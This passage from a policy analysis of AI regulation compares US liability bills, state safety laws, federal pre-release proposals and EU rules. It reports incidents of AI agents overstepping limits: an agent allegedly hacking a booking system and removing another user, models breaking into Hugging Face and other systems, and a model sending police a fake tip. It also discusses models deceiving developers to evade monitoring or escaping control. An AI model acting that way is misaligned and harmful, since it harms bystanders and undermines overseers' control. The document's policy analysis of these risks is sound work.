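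Licensing is weak here because officials usually judge one applicant at a time, and each of the 80 firms would look safe. The regulator would need to know how much firms delegate in total and which models they rely on. Nobody currently needs to collect that information for their own purposes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major business decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision, which would be a reasonable start.

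### What the rules would cost

Refusing to delegate to AI can lead to avoidable deaths. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial in which breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the work of reading scans by 44%. The trial did not measure deaths. Keeping a person in charge can also make decisions less accurate. In another trial, doctors working alone scored 74% on difficult diagnoses and doctors helped by an AI model scored 76%, while the model alone scored 92%.

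These results are a good argument against banning AI from medicine or requiring a human signature on everything, but a weaker argument against requiring fallbacks. The Swedish programme used AI to support radiologists, and some of them could use the time it saved to keep practising without it. Where the machine alone does better than the machine with a doctor, the law could let it decide and still require the hospital to be able to carry on when it fails. That would cost money, which in a poor country with few doctors might save more lives if spent on something else.

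Rules in one country may also drive the activity to another. If 20 of the firms move abroad to escape a limit of 60, and the harm crosses borders, the country loses the firms and still suffers the 1,000. This is a serious problem for financial trading and software, which can move easily. It matters less for hospitals, power grids and water systems, which must operate where their users live. A government can regulate these whatever its neighbours do and keep most of the benefit, since its own citizens will still have power when a shared model fails.

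Gradual disempowerment has no such local remedy, because no single regulator can make every country wait the way one could make the rival seed companies wait. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if some countries hold back, the strongest economies will be those whose people have given up the most control. They conclude that limits on AI's influence will depend on international coordination.

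## How US and EU law now divide the task for AI

As of December 2026, the United States relies mainly on lawsuits to control advanced AI, while the European Union relies mainly on rules set in advance. Congress has not passed safety rules for AI models, although California and New York have passed modest ones. The EU has regulated the most capable models since August 2025, but it has postponed many of its other AI rules until December 2027 or later.

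### Washington's preference for lawsuits

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety was to make sure "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026). David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, also thinks existing liability law would work better than new rules. Many Republicans also argue that regulation would help China catch up. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes safety commitments that AI executives signed at the White House in September. President Trump called them "morally binding", which suggests they are not legally binding.

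On 9 October, the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, went a little further. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing, the task force warned that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. A duty to report incidents is a rule set in advance, but this one is hard to follow or enforce. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes the consequences of ignoring it as unspecified.

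Legal experts doubt that existing law covers AI agents well. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is difficult when an agent breaks into a system without being told to. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian case in which a user only wanted a place in a full fitness class. He asked an agent to get him in, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Stanciuc also reports Weil's warning that current law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. Eastland adds that courts have few precedents to guide them.

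Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more optimistic about the courts when he testified to the Senate in September. He argued that judges have always adapted old liability principles to new situations, and that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair business practices could both apply to AI. But he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Courts adapt one case at a time, usually after someone has been hurt, so their flexibility helps much more with hacked booking systems than with a one-time disaster.

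### Bills that would make suing easier

Several proposals would strengthen liability. None has become law.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. Hawley argued in a statement that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car, so they should be able to sue the maker of a defective AI system. The summary in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* says federal and state attorneys general could also sue, which would help when no victim has enough reason to. The bill would also require foreign developers to register an agent in the United States. But it would make a deployer liable only in limited circumstances, such as when it substantially modifies a system or deliberately misuses it. The electricity company that sent its engineers home did neither, so victims of the blackout would have to rely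 on ordinary negligence law to sue it.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed a separate bill in the autumn of 2026, after AI models had broken into several organisations' systems. According to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, it would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Hawley had described it beforehand as covering "reckless" design and deployment. If the courts required proof of recklessness, victims would find it harder to prove their case than under negligence. Stanciuc describes a lower standard, under which developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.

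Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, published a model bill with a similar rule for catastrophic harm. The group argues that victims cannot prove negligence when a few laboratories control the evidence, and that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies that cannot test or fix the model.

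These are good reasons to change the law for harms that a developer could pay for. Suppose that a developer could pay $100 billion, and that victims' chance of winning would rise from 30% to 90% if they no longer had to prove carelessness.

| Harm | Expected payment if victims must prove carelessness | Expected payment if they need not |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $3 billion | $9 billion |
| $200 billion | $30 billion | $90 billion |
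| $16 trillion | $30 billion | $90 billion |

For a $10 billion accident, the change almost restores the right incentive. For a loss on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic, the developer would still expect to pay less than 1% of the harm. The earlier formula implies that the disaster would be about 180 times as likely as it should be, instead of about 530 times. Strict liability also lacks the advantage negligence has with firms that could pay for much but not all of a disaster.

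### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also give the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. All covered developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

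New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes an Illinois bill that is similar to both laws but adds independent outside audits.

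SB 53 does well on the test of knowledge because it gives officials information that only developers had. Most of its duties apply before anyone is hurt. Its supporters argue that, since nobody yet knows which precautions work best, making developers publish and follow their own plans is wiser than writing detailed standards that may turn out to be wrong.

The penalties are weak, however. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. In the trillion-dollar example, cutting $23 million from spending on care makes the disaster ten times as likely. A developer that broke its own plan to save that $23 million would lose money only if the state proved more than 23 separate violations. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. Neither law lets officials stop a release, so neither offers much protection against an irreversible mistake.

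The revenue threshold also fits the theory poorly, because the companies least able to pay for a disaster do not have to publish a plan. This matters less while most small companies cannot raise enough money to train such a model, but the cost of computing keeps falling.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also contribute by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A blackout across several states caused by an agent misreading a grid fault would probably not qualify, however much damage it did.

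### Federal proposals to act before release

Of the federal bills that would regulate AI before harm occurs, the FRONTIER Act has advanced furthest. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action after the bill's referral to House committees that day. The bill grew out of a June draft, the Great American AI Act. In an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the two sponsors argued that risks from AI "don't stop at state lines", so people's protection should not depend on where they live.

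According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans and license independent organisations to check them. BillTrack50's summary adds that the largest developers would face continuing assessments, and that the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The power to suspend development matters because a dangerous model can escape before its developer releases it.

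The bill would also cover more near misses than SB 53. California counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* counts any loss of control. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July hurt nobody, so California's loss-of-control rule would not have covered the incident, but the federal one probably would have.

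Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm to be approved before release. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the federal standards agency, write measurable standards for these systems. An independent auditor would have to confirm that a model met the standards before its developer could release it. The risks she lists include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and agents that escape from secure tests.

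Three other senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, have been negotiating their own bill. It would require developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Anthropic has shown lawmakers its own draft bill. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers periodically and would have to report any imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

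| Proposal | How it could stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary orders a suspension if a catastrophic risk is imminent | In House committees since July 2026 |
| Cantwell's framework | The developer cannot release the model until it passes an independent audit | Principles published in October 2026 |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | The government blocks the release, and the company can challenge this in court | No text published as of mid-September 2026 |
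| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department asks a federal judge to suspend release or use | Shown to lawmakers by October 2026 |

Cantwell's framework best fits the case for regulating before harm occurs, because it requires the developer to show that a model is safe, while Anthropic's draft requires the government to show that it is dangerous. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could act only against a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

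"Imminent" is the most restrictive word in that test. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, far more than 50, but a judge might well decide that such an unlikely event was not imminent. The draft also appears not to cover the blackout, even though it did 200 times the required damage, because it involved no weapon, attack or escape.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson calling the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating since June. A high threshold and a judge's approval have the advantage of making it harder for an administration to block a company's model for political reasons. The draft would also stop other federal agencies from suspending models under the same framework, which would be risky if the Commerce Department were slow or short of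 expertise.

### Who can override the states

No federal statute overrides state AI laws. The administration has tried to limit them in other ways, which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) sets out:

- An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
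- In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already overrides certain state AI laws to the extent that they conflict with it.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. No court had settled the question by late November. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any judge had ruled on the suits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against the original.

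The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but it would leave general law in place, including the state tort law that most lawsuits depend on. In November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law that protects people better than the federal one. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, objects that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing, and wants a federal law to replace it. The objection has some merit for reporting duties, since sending the same incident to several offices on different deadlines adds little safety, but it is a poor reason to remove state rules without replacing them.

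Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and any bill still pending then will have to be reintroduced. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks Democratic control could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

For now, neither safety regulation nor liability covers some possible AI catastrophes in the United States. An ordinary mistake by an AI agent, like the one that caused the blackout, can do more damage than the deployer could pay for and still not meet California's definition of catastrophic risk. Harm that builds up across many companies is not a "single incident", and each company's share would be hard to prove in court. Defenders of the American approach accept such gaps in exchange for faster innovation. They may be right to accept some of them, but a lawsuit cannot correct that choice afterwards if the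 harm is permanent.

### The EU's rules in advance

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for models and for the systems that people build with them. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

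Penalties in the EU are much larger than in California. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion. In the trillion-dollar example, where full care costs $115 million, that fine would make full care worthwhile even if the Commission caught only one violator in 13. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

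But the developer does not need permission to release such a model. It must tell the Commission within two weeks that its model has crossed the threshold, and then judges for itself whether the risk is acceptable. The Commission might therefore discover a danger only after release, which is too late if the model's weights are already on the internet.

The Act also has large exemptions. It does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It may also not cover a model that a company uses only internally, unless the company needs the model to provide a service to others or its use affects people's rights. California's law is stronger here because it addresses internal use directly.

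The EU has postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems, which include those that help to run electricity, gas and water supplies. The duties were due to apply from August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. Until then, the Act will not require anyone to design an electricity company's agent so that people can oversee it. Even then, the duties will generally apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly.

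The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. That is a fair point about compliance, but the delay gives companies another 16 months to hand decisions to AI systems and dismiss staff before the oversight rules begin. If companies lose the workers who could take over from those systems, a later rule may not bring those workers back.

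### What Europeans can sue for

The Commission planned two liability directives to go with the AI Act. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped claimants prove negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement among governments and the European Parliament. Negligence claims therefore still fall under 27 different national laws.

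The other directive, the new Product Liability Directive, survived. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their harm, but not that anyone was careless. If the evidence is too technical, a court can presume a defect or a causal link. It can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule, so the EU has also made some of these lawsuits harder by postponing the AI Act's duties.

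The directive makes it easier for victims to find someone to sue. A company that supplies a defective component, which can include an AI model, may be liable along with the maker of the finished product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can usually sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative in Europe. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to escape liability to victims.

However, it allows only individuals to claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. The table shows how these limits would apply to a European version of the blackout, assuming a defect in the agent caused it.

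| Loss | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A patient dies when a ventilator at home stops | Yes, through the family |
| Food spoils in a household's freezer | Yes |
| A furnace at a steelworks cracks as it cools | No, because only a business used it |
| A factory loses a week of sales | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A company's customer records are corrupted | No, because they were business data |

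Most of the $200 billion would probably fall in the last three rows. National law may allow some of those claims, but usually only if the claimant proves fault. The standard defence of the limits is that businesses can insure their own property and settle financial losses in their contracts. That works for a steelworks and its electricity supplier, but less well for the steelworks and an AI developer it has never dealt with, particularly as insurers are now excluding AI from their policies.

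The directive doesn't ensure that developers can pay damages. It sets no upper limit on damages but doesn't require developers to carry insurance, so bankruptcy still limits what victims can recover. It also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, where there may be no one to sue who could pay.

The right to compensation also expires, normally ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A shipyard worker who breathed asbestos in the 1940s and fell ill in the 1970s could have missed even the longer deadline.

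A manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. What the company itself knew is irrelevant, so a developer cannot qualify for the defence by avoiding research. The defence is most likely to succeed when the danger is unfamiliar, and regulators are also least likely to have written a rule for such dangers. Supporters argue that companies would hesitate to sell anything new without the defence, but member states can choose not to allow it.

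The EU's two tools can both fail to cover a very large harm, such as a market crash caused by AI trading agents. The AI Act does not list trading as a high-risk use, and the Product Liability Directive excludes purely financial losses. Older financial rules require trading firms to test their algorithms and be able to shut them off. But those rules mostly address each firm separately, while the danger that Ross and colleagues identified comes from many firms' models making the same mistake at once.
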